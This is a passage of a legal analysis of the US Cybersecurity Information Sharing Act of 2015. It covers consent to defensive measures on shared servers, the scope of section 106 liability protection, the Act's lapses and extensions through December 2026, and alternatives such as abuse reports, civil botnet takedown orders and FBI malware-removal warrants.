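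The tenant's argument that the virtual machine is its own system also supports this second reading. If a virtual machine is separate enough from the hardware for the tenant to defend it, it is probably separate enough for the tenant to have a say in what the host does inside it. But the Act does not require a system to be "of" only one party, and a court could hold that the host and the tenant both have authority over the same machine.

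The host faces less legal risk if it acts from outside the tenant's virtual machine. When it disconnects the machine from the network, it changes the settings of its own equipment and leaves the tenant's files intact. The tenant might object that a web server nobody can reach is "unusable", but the Act omits the separate wording on inaccessible systems that the House had passed in H.R. 1560, which supports the host. A long disconnection might still count as substantial harm.

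### Who can consent when several parties share a machine

Under the exclusion, consent must come from a party "authorized to provide consent", but the Act does not explain who that is. The natural approach is to ask which part of the system the measure would change and who has the right to control that part.

The design studio owns its server but keeps it in the host's data center. The host owns the building, the power supply and the network switch, so it can install a filter on the switch, or consent to one, without asking the studio. The host alone cannot consent to the payments company logging in to the server, because the server belongs to the studio. Cutting the power would make the server unusable, so the host would need the studio's agreement for that to fall within the definition of a defensive measure.

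If the studio rented a virtual machine instead, the studio could consent to changes inside it, and the host could consent to changes in the equipment around it. The payments company would be safest with signed consent from both. If only the host signed, whether it had the right to let outsiders into the studio's machine would depend largely on its contract with the studio.

End users usually have no say in how a firm defends its systems. A shopper may have an account on the studio's website, but the site is not the shopper's information system, so the studio can have a contractor delete malware from it without asking every customer. Monitoring the site does not require the shopper's consent either. If the malware has spread to the shopper's own laptop, however, the shopper must consent to its removal there, and neither the studio nor the host can give that consent. An employer can consent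 for the computers it issues to its staff but not for a phone that an employee bought.

An intruder who controls the studio's server cannot consent to defensive measures on it. The case is harder when an attacker rents a virtual machine to attack others, because that tenant may be the only party able to consent to changes inside the machine and has good reason to refuse. The payments company can then ask only the host, which can disconnect the machine from outside and may have reserved the right to erase it.

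### Consent given before an attack

The Act requires written consent but does not say when a party must give it, so firms can put consent in contracts they sign before an attack. Waiting until an attack begins would often be impractical.

A managed security contract is the clearest example. The client pays a specialist firm to watch its network and respond to attacks, and the contract lists the systems and the permitted responses. The Act refers to consent for "such defensive measure", which suggests the client must agree to identifiable measures. A contract that lets the specialist isolate computers, cancel passwords and delete malware should be enough without naming each program. A clause allowing "any action necessary" would be easier to dispute, especially if the specialist shut down a factory's control system. The Act also requires the specialist to protect the indicators and measures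 it uses against unauthorized access.

A host can also obtain its tenants' written consent through terms of service that let it scan virtual machines, suspend them and remove malicious files. Courts routinely enforce agreements that customers accept by clicking a button, and there is no obvious reason why such an agreement could not contain written consent, although the Act does not define the term. The wording matters more, because a tenant that agrees to suspension for abuse has not clearly agreed to let the host enter its machine and delete programs.

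The other party must also have given its consent "to that private entity", meaning the firm that runs the measure. The studio's agreement with its host therefore does not by itself cover the payments company. The host could offer terms under which tenants authorize it to approve outside help during an attack, which would give it a good claim to be "authorized to provide consent" on their behalf.

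Firms can also agree to defend each other's systems. A group of banks might agree that any member may run certain tools on another member's computers if an attack spreads between them. Each measure would have to protect the bank whose computers it ran on, and the agreement should explain how. Antitrust law need not deter them, because the Act's exemption also covers assistance that private entities give each other in preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat.

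### The contracts that section 108(g) preserves

Section 108(g) of the Act, codified in the U.S. Code section titled *Construction and preemption*, provides that nothing in the Act amends, repeals or supersedes any existing or future contract, expressly including terms of service. This covers contracts between non-Federal entities and contracts between a non-Federal entity and a federal agency. The section also preserves trade secrets and intellectual property rights.

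A firm can therefore breach a contract by using a measure the Act permits. Many hosts might reasonably forbid tenants to run aggressive scanning tools that could disturb other tenants. A tenant that runs one on its own virtual machine may be operating a defensive measure, but the host can still enforce the ban. A host may likewise owe damages if, to stop an attack, it breaks a promise to keep a tenant's service running or never to open the tenant's files.

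Section 108(k) of the Act overrides any state law that "restricts or otherwise expressly regulates" an activity the Act authorizes, so a state legislature could not forbid a firm from running an authorized measure on its own network. But two firms can impose much the same restriction on each other by contract, and the Act leaves it in place.

Contracts can limit consent in the same way. A hospital might let a security firm isolate office computers at any hour but require a telephone call before the firm touches a patient monitor. If the firm disconnects a monitor without calling, it acts without the hospital's consent. It could not rely on the Act, and the hospital could also sue for breach of contract.

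The Act does not say how a party withdraws consent. It does not require the withdrawal to be in writing, so a firm should stop when a client tells it to, even by telephone. The firm could argue that the exclusion refers to a party that "has provided consent", which remains literally true after that party changes its mind. This argument is weak because the permission depends on the consent of the party whose system it is, and a client that has told the firm to stop no longer consents in any ordinary sense.

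A client's withdrawal of consent is harder to assess when the contract requires thirty days' notice. Section 108(g) preserves the notice period, and a client that ends the service early may owe money. But the notice period does not necessarily entitle the security firm to stay on the client's network until it ends. If the client has cancelled the firm's passwords, getting back in by another route would closely resemble the unauthorized access that the CFAA prohibits. It is unsettled whether a client can agree in advance not to withdraw consent, and a firm would be unwise to keep deleting files on the assumption that it can.

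### Systems in other countries

Section 104(b)(1) does not require the system to be in the United States. If the payments company keeps its servers in Ireland, they are still its own systems. If an Irish subsidiary owns them, this is less certain, because a subsidiary is normally a separate legal person. A short written agreement between the two companies would remove the doubt.

A foreign company, like an American one, can consent to another firm defending its systems, unless it is a "foreign power". The 2015 Act takes that term from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, where it includes foreign governments and entities that they direct and control. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice confirm that the Act's protections for sharing extend to foreign corporations that are not foreign powers. The same should be true for defensive measures, which the departments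 were not discussing, because the permission to operate them also uses the term "non-Federal entity".

The Act's permission does not cover a security firm's contract work to protect a foreign ministry's network, even if the minister consents in writing. That work can still be lawful, because the ministry's consent is authorization under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Foreign law is a more serious problem abroad. The Act's phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law" can override American statutes, but an Irish court has no reason to treat it as overriding Irish ones. A firm that monitors or alters a computer in Ireland still has to comply with Irish law on privacy and computer misuse.

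### Authority belongs to whoever holds the machine

The 2015 Act gives authority over a computer to the party that holds it, and being attacked does not give a victim that authority. The party that most wants to stop an attack may therefore lack the power to do so. The studio can delete the program on its server and the host can block the program's traffic, but the payments company, which has the strongest reason to act, must ask one of them for help.

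Neither of them has to agree, because under section 108(i) nothing in the Act makes a firm liable for declining to take part in the activities the Act authorizes. The host may act where the victim may not, but the Act gives the victim no way to make the host act.

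## Protection from lawsuits, and the Act's expiry date

A host willing to help the payments company will want to know who could sue it afterwards. Section 106 of the 2015 Act (6 U.S.C. § 1505) bars suits over two of the activities the Act permits, monitoring and sharing, but does not mention the third, operating a defensive measure. The protection is also temporary. The Act lapsed twice between October 2025 and February 2026, and at the start of December 2026 it was due to expire again on December 11.

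### The suits that section 106 bars

Section 106(a) bars lawsuits in any court against a private entity for monitoring an information system in accordance with the Act. If someone sues anyway, the court must promptly dismiss the case. Section 106(b) gives the same protection for sharing or receiving a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure.

The firm does not have to prove that it was careful. Suppose an employee of the payments company sues because its scanner read her private messages. If the company was scanning its own network for a cybersecurity purpose, the court must dismiss her claim, even if a less intrusive scanner would have worked as well. But the court still has to decide whether the company met the Act's conditions, and the suit could last much longer if she has evidence that managers used the scanner to find out who was applying for other jobs.

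Section 106 protects only private entities. A county tax office may share an indicator under the Act, but the section does not bar a suit against it. The section also covers only civil claims, so a firm facing a criminal charge has to rely on the Act's permissions.

Section 105 separately limits regulators. Once the payments company has given the federal government an indicator or a defensive measure under the Act, no federal, state, tribal or local government may use it to regulate the company's lawful activities or bring an enforcement action over them. A regulator may still use the material for rules that specifically concern preventing or mitigating threats to information systems.

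### Conditions on sharing

A firm that breaks the Act's rules on sharing can lose the protection of section 106(b). The main rules are these:

- The material must be a cyber threat indicator or a defensive measure, and the firm must share it for a cybersecurity purpose.
- The firm must first screen an indicator for unrelated personal information. The payments company should take out the names of customers whose passwords the program tried, but it can leave in the address of the studio's server.
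- The recipient must obey the sender's lawful restrictions, and both firms must guard the material against unauthorized access.
- A firm that shares electronically with the federal government must generally use the channel that the Department of Homeland Security runs, which accepts automated feeds, a web form and email. One exception covers a regulated firm that tells its own federal regulator about a threat.

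Firms can easily overlook the federal channel for sharing indicators with the government. If the payments company bypasses it and emails an indicator straight to an FBI agent it knows, the Act still permits the sharing, but section 106 does not bar a suit over it. Firms do not need to use the channel when they share with each other.

The rule on personal information is less strict, because it depends on what the firm knows when it shares the information. A company that reviews a log and honestly fails to notice a customer's name has not broken the rule.

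The Act exempts the sharing of cyber threat information between firms from antitrust law, but under section 108(e) nothing in the Act permits price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. For example, two banks may tell each other which internet addresses are sending stolen passwords, but the exemption would not help them if they agreed to label a rival payment app's servers as malicious so that both could block its customers.

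The Act also gives some protection to the material that firms share with the government. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) says that this material is exempt from federal and state freedom-of-information laws, and that sharing it does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection. For example, a company can send the government a lawyer's memo describing an attack without giving an opponent in a later lawsuit grounds to argue that it waived privilege.

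### What a firm can plead when it operates a defensive measure

The liability protection in section 106 covers only monitoring, sharing and receipt, not defensive measures. Lawyers' summaries sometimes make it sound wider. Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* describes firms as free to monitor, take defensive measures and share, all with a safe harbor from civil liability. Lawfare refers to liability protection for actions consistent with the statute.

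The omission looks deliberate. The rule on regulators, which comes immediately before section 106 in the U.S. Code, lists "monitoring, operating defensive measures, or sharing cyber threat indicators." Congress clearly had all three activities in mind, and a court will probably conclude that it chose to protect only some of them from suit.

A firm sued for running a defensive measure can still cite the permission in section 104(b) and its "notwithstanding" phrase. This is a good defense against a claim that the measure itself was illegal, for example because a state statute prohibited that kind of filtering. It is a weaker defense against a claim that the firm ran a lawful measure carelessly. The firm would argue that nobody can owe damages for doing what Congress expressly authorized, and the plaintiff would reply that Congress did not authorize firms to run defensive measures badly.

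The structure of the Act favors the person suing. The permission to monitor begins with the same "notwithstanding" phrase, so if that phrase defeated every lawsuit, Congress would have had little need for section 106(a). Congress may have added section 106(a) only to get monitoring cases dismissed quickly, but that reading relies heavily on the word "promptly".

The firm could also argue that the Act preempts the claim, since section 108(k) overrides state law that "restricts or otherwise expressly regulates" an authorized activity. A state statute on network filters fits that description. Negligence law applies to everyone and does not expressly regulate defensive measures, so it is probably not preempted. The firm's best argument is that a large damages award "restricts" an activity as effectively as a statute does, but the word "otherwise" suggests that Congress meant express restrictions.

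*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Wiley, calls the "notwithstanding" phrase and preemption critical to firms' confidence that they could share information without costly litigation. That is fair for sharing, where section 106 also protects firms from liability. A firm operating a defensive measure has the phrase and preemption but not section 106's liability protection.

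Section 106(c) also leaves every ordinary defense available. The firm can deny that it owed the other party a duty of care, or that its measure caused the loss. In many states it can invoke the economic loss rule, which usually bars negligence claims for financial loss without injury or property damage. It can also rely on a contract that limits its liability. These defenses may well succeed, but the firm has to argue them in court, sometimes after months of producing documents.

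### A faulty blocking tool

Suppose the payments company writes a tool that recognizes the password-guessing program's traffic and blocks any machine that sends it. The company gives the tool to the studio's host, which installs it on its own network switches. Because of a fault, the tool mistakes the login traffic of an online pharmacy, another of the host's tenants, for the program's and cuts the pharmacy off for two days. The pharmacy loses $80,000 in sales and sues the payments company and the host.

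The payments company has a strong defense because it shared a defensive measure with another firm for a cybersecurity purpose, and the Act does not require a shared tool to work properly. If the pharmacy argued that it was suing over the writing of the tool rather than the sharing, a court would probably reject the distinction, since the tool reached the host only because the company shared it.

The pharmacy has a better argument from the definition, which excludes any measure that substantially harms someone else's system. If two days offline counts as substantial harm, the tool may not have been a defensive measure, and section 106(b) may not cover sharing it. The company would answer that a court should judge the tool by what its makers designed it to do, and that the pharmacy's machine and files were intact throughout. The Act does not settle the question. The company would have been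 safer sharing a list of the addresses that sent the traffic, because such a list is an indicator, and the exclusion does not apply to indicators.

The host is more exposed. Section 106 protects it from lawsuits over receiving the tool and monitoring the traffic, but the pharmacy is complaining that the host ran the tool and broke the pharmacy's service. The pharmacy could allege negligence because the host did not test the tool first, and the host would raise the defenses described above. A breach of contract claim would be simpler. If the host promised to keep the pharmacy online, the Act leaves that promise in force, along with any clause limiting compensation to a partial refund.

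Section 106(b) bars any suit for the sharing, whoever brings it, so it appears to bar the host from recovering its losses from the payments company. The answer might differ if the company had sold the tool with a written warranty, because the host would then argue that it was suing over a broken promise, a claim that section 108(g) preserves. Without a warranty, the host probably bears whatever part of the loss the pharmacy can recover.

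The host could have avoided most of this by running the tool for a day in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. Section 106(a) protects this recording because it is monitoring, and the results would have shown the pharmacy's name.

### No duty to act on a warning

Instead of sharing a tool, the payments company might send the host the address of the studio's server and a description of the program running there. Under section 106(c), nothing in the Act creates a duty to share an indicator, or "a duty to warn or act based on the receipt" of one. The host may read the report, do nothing and not tell the studio, without breaching the Act.

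By contrast, according to Lawfare, the Act in effect obliges federal agencies to share indicators and defensive measures with each other and with private firms in a timely manner. That duty does not extend to taking an infected server offline.

Section 106(c) does not cancel duties from other sources. A host may have promised its tenants that it would investigate reports of abuse, or a regulator may require it to respond to incidents. In a negligence suit, the payments company could use its own report to show that the host knew about the program and let the attack continue. The host would answer that it had no duty to protect strangers from an intruder, which is often a good defense in American tort law. It could hardly claim that section 106(b) bars the suit, since the company would be suing over the host's failure to act, not its receipt of the report.

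The rule has a sensible purpose. A large host may receive thousands of indicators a day through automated feeds, many of them wrong or out of date. If each one created a duty to act, a cautious host might decline to receive any. But victims such as the payments company bear the risk that the host won't act on their reports.

### Two lapses and three extensions

Section 111 originally set the Act to expire on 30 September 2025. Congress has since extended it three times, each time in a law that also funded the government.

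| Date | Event | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Original term ends; first lapse begins | |
| 12 November 2025 | First extension | 30 January 2026 |
| 30 January 2026 | First extension ends; second lapse begins | |
| 3 February 2026 | Second extension | 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | Third extension | 11 December 2026 |

The first lapse lasted about six weeks. It began the night federal agencies' funding ran out, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025), and ended with the law that reopened them. The second lapse lasted only a few days. On 22 January, before it began, the House passed a funding bill that would extend the Act, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*, but President Trump did not sign the extension until 3 February.

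Congress acted earlier the third time. MeriTalk's *Senate Passes Stopgap Funding Bill Extending Key Tech Programs* reports that the Senate approved a stopgap funding bill by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August. The House later accepted it. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reports that the President signed it on 2 September, four weeks before the Act would have lapsed again.

Neither law improved the legal position of a firm operating a defensive measure. Perkins Coie notes that the November law did not amend the Act's provisions, and Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* reports that the February law changed only the expiry date.

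### What a lapse removes and what it leaves

A lapse does not make sharing illegal. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Allowed to Sunset* (2025) explained that firms could go on sharing but could no longer rely on the Act if someone objected. They lose the three permissions, the protection from lawsuits, the antitrust exemption and the preemption of state law. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) suggested that companies reconsider their practices while the Act was out of force and consult a policy statement that predates it.

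How much the Act's expiry matters depends on what a firm is doing. If the payments company had shared its faulty tool on 15 October 2025, it would have lost its best defense, and the pharmacy could have sued both the company and the host. If the host had run the tool that day, it would have lost less protection, because section 106 never covered running it. The host would have lost the "notwithstanding" phrase and preemption, but the CFAA still would not have prohibited it from filtering traffic on its own switches.

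Even after the Act expires, section 111(b) keeps it in effect for any action it authorized before the expiry date, and for information that a firm obtained through such an action. If the employee had sued in October 2025 over messages the scanner read in August, the court would still have had to dismiss her claim.

The clause is harder to apply to activity that continues past the deadline. A filter that the host installed in August and left running in October was probably doing something new each day, so the permission would cover it only until 30 September. The position is less clear for an indicator that the payments company collected in September and shared in October. The company could argue that the Act stays in effect for the information, even when it is shared later. Mayer Brown took the more cautious view that the protections did not apply to exchanges after 30 September, which is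 the safer assumption for a firm that has a choice.

It is also unclear whether the extensions protect what firms did during the lapses. Wiley's commentary describes the February law as a retroactive renewal from the original expiry date. If Congress only changed the end date, the Act now reads as though it had never lapsed, which supports Wiley's view. But courts generally presume that a new law does not take away a claim someone already has unless Congress clearly says so, and the pharmacy could rely on that presumption. During the first lapse, Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, introduced a bill that would have made the liability protections expressly retroactive.

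### What happened to sharing during the lapses

After the first lapse began, Wiley Connect warned that the uncertainty could discourage sharing. Bloomberg Government reported that the Department of Homeland Security would keep its sharing platform running, and Computer Weekly later judged that the effect on sharing appeared to have been limited.

Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, gave a similar account a year later. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said that he had not seen "too much change", but that the Act's uncertain status may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share information or from sharing more. He also blamed staff and funding cuts for a drop in alerts from the federal cybersecurity agency.

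The lapses are weak evidence of what would happen if the Act ended for good. Daniel mainly sees companies that had already set up their sharing arrangements and had good reason to keep them going through a six-week gap that everyone expected Congress to close. His alliance's traffic doesn't include firms that never joined. The lapses are even weaker evidence about defensive measures, which neither Daniel nor Computer Weekly discussed.

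### The proposal for a ten-year renewal

The proposal that has advanced furthest is section 1706 of the House's annual defense bill, which would extend the Act through 2035. According to Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*, the House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026. MeriTalk reports that section 1706 would also define artificial intelligence and critical infrastructure, update the federal procedures for sharing, and address the use of AI "deployed strictly for cybersecurity purposes". The government would have to maintain its ability to share indicators and defensive measures in real time, and to offer voluntary technical help to firms that use them. None of the changes MeriTalk lists would extend section 106 to firms that operate defensive measures.

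Peters has a second bill that would extend the Act through fiscal 2035 without changing it. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a bill by its chairman, Andrew Garbarino, that would renew the Act with selected changes. In October, Roll Call found no sign that the House would vote on Garbarino's bill before the end of the year.

Thirty-five business associations wrote to the leaders of the two armed services committees on 1 November in support of section 1706. They argued that advanced AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed, so defenders have to share information faster, and that defenders will do so only if they are certain of their legal position (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Other industry groups had written in July about Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse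 through which companies and agencies detect and patch vulnerabilities. According to Federal News Network, those groups said the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle depended on the Act's protections.

The associations are right that delay is harmful when an attack takes minutes, but Daniel's account makes it less clear that legal uncertainty has been causing much delay. A fairer version of their case is that companies need several years of certainty before they invest in new automated sharing systems, and a series of two- to eight-month extensions does not provide that.

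Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long renewal. He told Roll Call that he would support one if Congress adopted an amendment to "prevent the government from trying to restrict speech", and gave the example of sending the FBI to Twitter's headquarters. He objects in particular to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's past efforts to influence what social media companies removed. Peters has accused him of confusing the Act with the agency, which has the same initials. Paul has not said that firms should share less about attacks or have less protection when they do. Starks reports that the Trump administration's own cyber officials have asked for a straightforward extension.

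Daniel would prefer a medium-length renewal of the Act in its current form, to give Congress time to rewrite it for AI. He thinks the existing definitions already cover much of what AI requires, but would like them to include distillation attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

### Where renewal stood on 3 December 2026

On 3 December 2026 the Act was in force but due to expire eight days later. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, a blog post of 23 November 2026, noted that experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, wanted a long-term renewal.

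The defense bill was at risk of failing for reasons unrelated to cybersecurity. The Senate's version does not renew the Act, and an attempt to begin debating that version failed in July. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported in early December that some key lawmakers feared the bill would fail for the first time in decades, because of divisions over the war with Iran and its cost of more than $1 trillion. Negotiators were considering attaching the defense bill to the next stopgap funding bill.

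That stopgap was the more likely way to extend the Act. Government funding was due to run out on the same day as the Act, and CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another short-term measure as seemingly inevitable, though the parties had not agreed on one. The White House had asked for funding to continue until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). A new stopgap would extend the Act only if Congress included an extension in it, as it did in each of the three earlier funding laws.

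A longer renewal may depend on the next Congress. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, as The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) noted, so Paul will lose his chairmanship. Peters is retiring, and the next most senior Democrat on the committee, Maggie Hassan, co-sponsored his bill to extend the Act, including section 106, unchanged for ten years.

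## Lawful ways to stop a threat on someone else's machine

The payments company may not delete the password-guessing program from the design studio's server, but it can report the program to the studio's host, seek a court order, or go to the FBI. A presidential memorandum of August 2026 also created a government-supervised program in which vetted companies may break into foreign criminals' systems.

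How much any of these helps depends partly on how fast the attacker works. The FBI warned in November 2026 about a tool that automates intrusions. According to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*, Brett Leatherman of the FBI's cyber branch said that some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after targeting an organization. A response that takes a week can still end a long password-guessing campaign, but it would come too late to prevent a break-in that fast.

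### Reporting to the host

Public registries list the company responsible for each block of internet addresses, usually with an email address for reporting abuse. The payments company can identify the studio's host in minutes and send it the server's address, the times of the failed logins and a description of the traffic. The 2015 Act protects the payments company from lawsuits for sharing these indicators if it meets the Act's conditions.

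The host can suspend the studio's account or disconnect the server from its network without anyone's approval. Either step takes the studio's website offline, so a careful host may first try to block only the malicious traffic. If the studio owns the server, someone at the studio must still find and delete the program.

The best measurements of how long this takes come from websites that spread malware. In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (2012), Marie Vasek and Tyler Moore sent reports about some infected sites and withheld them for others. One day after a detailed report, 32 percent of the sites were clean, compared with 13 percent of unreported sites. After 16 days, the figures were 62 and 45 percent. Reports that barely described the malware worked about as well as no report, so the payments company should include its logs.

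The Swiss project abuse.ch, which collects the addresses of malware sites and reports them to hosts, gave similar figures in January 2019. Sites stayed online for more than eight days on average after a report, and for more than a month at some large Chinese networks.

These figures are old and concern websites rather than attacks in progress. A large cloud provider with a well-staffed abuse desk may act within hours on a clear report of an attack, but a victim cannot count on that.

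Some hosts will not act at all. The 2015 Act does not require them to, and "bulletproof" hosts attract criminal customers by promising to ignore complaints. The payments company could then ask the network that connects such a host to the internet to cut it off, but its operator may hesitate to disconnect the host's innocent customers. Even a cooperative host can only remove the intruder from its own machines, so if the intruder has copied the program to five other hosts, the company has to send five more reports.

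The federal government has begun to help with this kind of request. Help Net Security's *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (2026) describes the Threat Disruption Center, a unit of the Homeland Security Task Force that sends intelligence about foreign criminal networks to participating companies. The companies can then pause victims' payments, take down malicious domains or ban accounts under their own terms of service, while the government handles prosecutions and court-authorized seizures. A host may trust a report from the center more than one from a stranger, which should save time. But the center concentrates on large scam, cybercrime and sextortion networks, so it may not act on a report of one hijacked server at a design studio.

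### Civil court orders

A victim can also ask a federal court to order hosts and domain registries to act. Microsoft has done this since 2010, mostly against botnets, which are networks of infected computers under one controller. A case usually proceeds in four steps:

1. The firm maps the domain names and servers on which the attackers depend.
2. It sues the attackers, often as unnamed "John Does", and asks for a temporary restraining order. The court can keep the case secret and grant the order without notifying the defendants, since a warning would let them move their servers.
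3. Registries and hosts carry out the order by transferring domains to the plaintiff or switching off servers.
4. The firm asks for a longer injunction before the temporary order expires, normally within 14 days.

This usually stays within the own-network limit because the companies that control the domains and servers make the changes themselves, so the plaintiff never has to log in to anyone else's machine.

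A firm that goes to court needs its own legal claim. Microsoft has typically relied on the right to sue under the CFAA, on trademark law where attackers misuse its name, and on trespass to chattels, a tort that covers interference with someone's property. The payments company could use the CFAA if the intruder got into customers' accounts and the response cost at least $5,000. If the intruder had also copied the company's login page, the company could add a trademark claim.

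Two cases from 2013 show how far such orders can reach and how attackers can recover from them. That June, Microsoft obtained an order from a federal court in North Carolina against more than 1,400 botnets built with Citadel, a program that stole banking passwords and blocked infected computers from reaching antivirus websites. When those computers connected to Microsoft's sinkhole, Microsoft sent them a new settings file that removed the block.

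Roman Hüssy, who runs abuse.ch, objected that Microsoft was changing the settings of strangers' computers without their consent. He also found that nearly a quarter of the roughly 4,000 domains in the operation already belonged to security researchers' sinkholes. Microsoft replied that the court's order allowed it to unblock the websites. An American court can therefore authorize a firm to do what the 2015 Act does not, at least when the change is this small. But many of Citadel's victims were abroad, and a court in North Carolina cannot make such a change lawful under another country's laws.

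In December 2013, Microsoft acted against ZeroAccess, a botnet of nearly two million computers that generated fake clicks on advertisements. A Texas court let Microsoft take over 49 domains and block traffic between computers in the United States and 18 IP addresses in Europe, where police seized the servers. Infected computers passed instructions directly to one another, so the operators could still reach them, and Microsoft said in advance that it did not expect to destroy the network. The operators soon sent out an update containing the words "WHITE FLAG" and appeared to give up. But the security company SecureWorks saw the botnet return in 2014 and again in January 2015, when it counted about 55,000 machines.

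An order can also harm innocent people. In June 2014, a Nevada court gave Microsoft control of more than 20 domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose customers used them to reach their home and office computers. Criminals were using some of the addresses, and Microsoft planned to filter out their traffic and let everyone else's through. Its system could not handle the volume, and No-IP said that millions of legitimate users lost service. Microsoft returned the domains within days and settled the case in July. No-IP had no chance to warn the court of this risk because the court heard only from Microsoft before granting the order.

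The best-documented case is Trickbot, which had infected more than a million devices since 2016 and helped criminals install ransomware. Microsoft and a financial industry group sued in Virginia on 6 October 2020. Their claims included trademark and CFAA violations, and copyright infringement because Trickbot's developers had allegedly copied Microsoft's code. The court ordered hosts to disable the addresses of Trickbot's servers and stop providing services to its operators.

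Microsoft reported on 20 October that it had disabled 62 of the 69 servers it first identified. The operators had tried to bring 59 new ones online, and Microsoft and its partners had disabled all but one of those. In all, they disabled 94 percent of the known servers in under two weeks, although the Washington Post reported that U.S. Cyber Command, part of the military, had separately attacked Trickbot at about the same time. The damage did not last, and the security company Check Point ranked Trickbot as the most widespread malware in the world in May 2021. The operators did not shut it down until early 2022. Microsoft had mainly wanted to keep Trickbot from disrupting the November 2020 election, so even a temporary effect was useful.

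RaccoonO365 was a subscription service that sold kits for building fake Microsoft login pages. In September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had used an order from a New York court to seize 338 of the service's websites. It estimated that the service's customers had stolen at least 5,000 passwords in 94 countries since July 2024. Cloudflare, which carried many of the sites, banned accounts and put up warning pages over about a week. Microsoft expected the operators to try to rebuild. Arrests make a rebuilt service less likely, but a civil court cannot order them. Nigerian police arrested three suspects in December, including the alleged developer.

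In January 2026, Google used both a court case and its control over its own products against IPIDEA. IPIDEA sold access to millions of phones and other home devices, which its customers used to disguise where their traffic came from. Many of the owners did not know that an app on their device contained IPIDEA's code. Google took legal action to shut down the domains the devices used to find which servers to contact, and its security software began removing the apps from certified Android devices. Google said it had reduced the number of devices available to IPIDEA by millions, but did not claim to have eliminated the network.

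The payments company is in a weaker position than Microsoft or Google. It can get a temporary order within days of filing, but the investigation needed for a good application may take months, and few firms have a team to do it. A court order is also of little use against an intruder on a single hijacked server in the United States. The studio and its host are easy to find and have no reason to protect the intruder, so calling them will usually be quicker. A lawsuit makes more sense if the intruder controls thousands of machines through a few domains that an American registry can transfer.

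### Removal by law enforcement under a warrant

The government can enter the studio's server and delete the program, as the payments company wants to do. If investigators know where a server is, they can apply to a judge in that district. Since December 2016, Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure has also let one judge issue a warrant for remote access to damaged computers in five or more districts, so the FBI no longer has to go to a judge in each district in a botnet case. The FBI does not need the owners' consent, but it must make reasonable efforts to notify them.

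The FBI used this power against PlugX, a spying program that had spread between Windows computers on USB drives. In September 2023, a French security company, Sekoia, took over the internet address of an abandoned command server for seven dollars, and tens of thousands of infected computers began contacting it each day. Sekoia found it could send a command that would make PlugX delete itself, but let national authorities decide whether to use it.

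The French police led the operation that followed. In August 2024, the FBI obtained the first of nine warrants from a court in Pennsylvania. The FBI tested the deletion command to make sure it would not affect legitimate files, then sent it to infected computers in the United States. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the command had removed PlugX from about 4,258 of them. The FBI notified the owners through their internet providers.

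About 16 months passed between Sekoia's takeover of the PlugX server and the end of the American operation, but there was little urgency because the original operators no longer controlled the server. An operation in 2021 was faster. On 2 March, Microsoft disclosed flaws in its Exchange email software that hackers were using to plant small programs called web shells on servers, so that they could return later. Many owners failed to remove them. By 13 April, the FBI had obtained a warrant and deleted web shells from hundreds of American servers by sending commands through the shells themselves. The FBI did not fix the flaws, so servers without Microsoft's update could be attacked again.

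Six weeks is a better guide to an emergency than 16 months, but it is still slow for a victim under attack. The FBI wants to move faster. In a strategy published on 9 September 2026 and summarized in Mondaq's *Declassified*, the FBI says it can send specialists within hours of a significant incident. The strategy also includes a program of court-authorized tools for remote surveillance and disruption, for use when ordinary investigative methods are not enough. Deleting malware could still take longer than sending specialists, because investigators need a warrant and a tested command first.

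The payments company can report the attack, but it cannot make the FBI take the case. The Bureau will give priority to hospitals, power grids and malware on thousands of machines. According to MeriTalk, the FBI advises establishing a relationship with the Bureau and reporting suspected intrusions promptly. The design studio has less to fear from a report than it might expect, because the strategy includes a promise to pursue attackers instead of victims and to collect only evidence of the crime.

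An American warrant gives no authority under foreign law, so the FBI generally relies on partners to clean computers in other countries.

### Private operations under the August 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed the memorandum, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), on 12 August 2026. It directs the National Coordination Center, a federal law enforcement body in the same task force as the Threat Disruption Center, to create a program of private cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. These groups' crimes include ransomware, phishing, financial fraud, sextortion and impersonation scams, according to the White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*.

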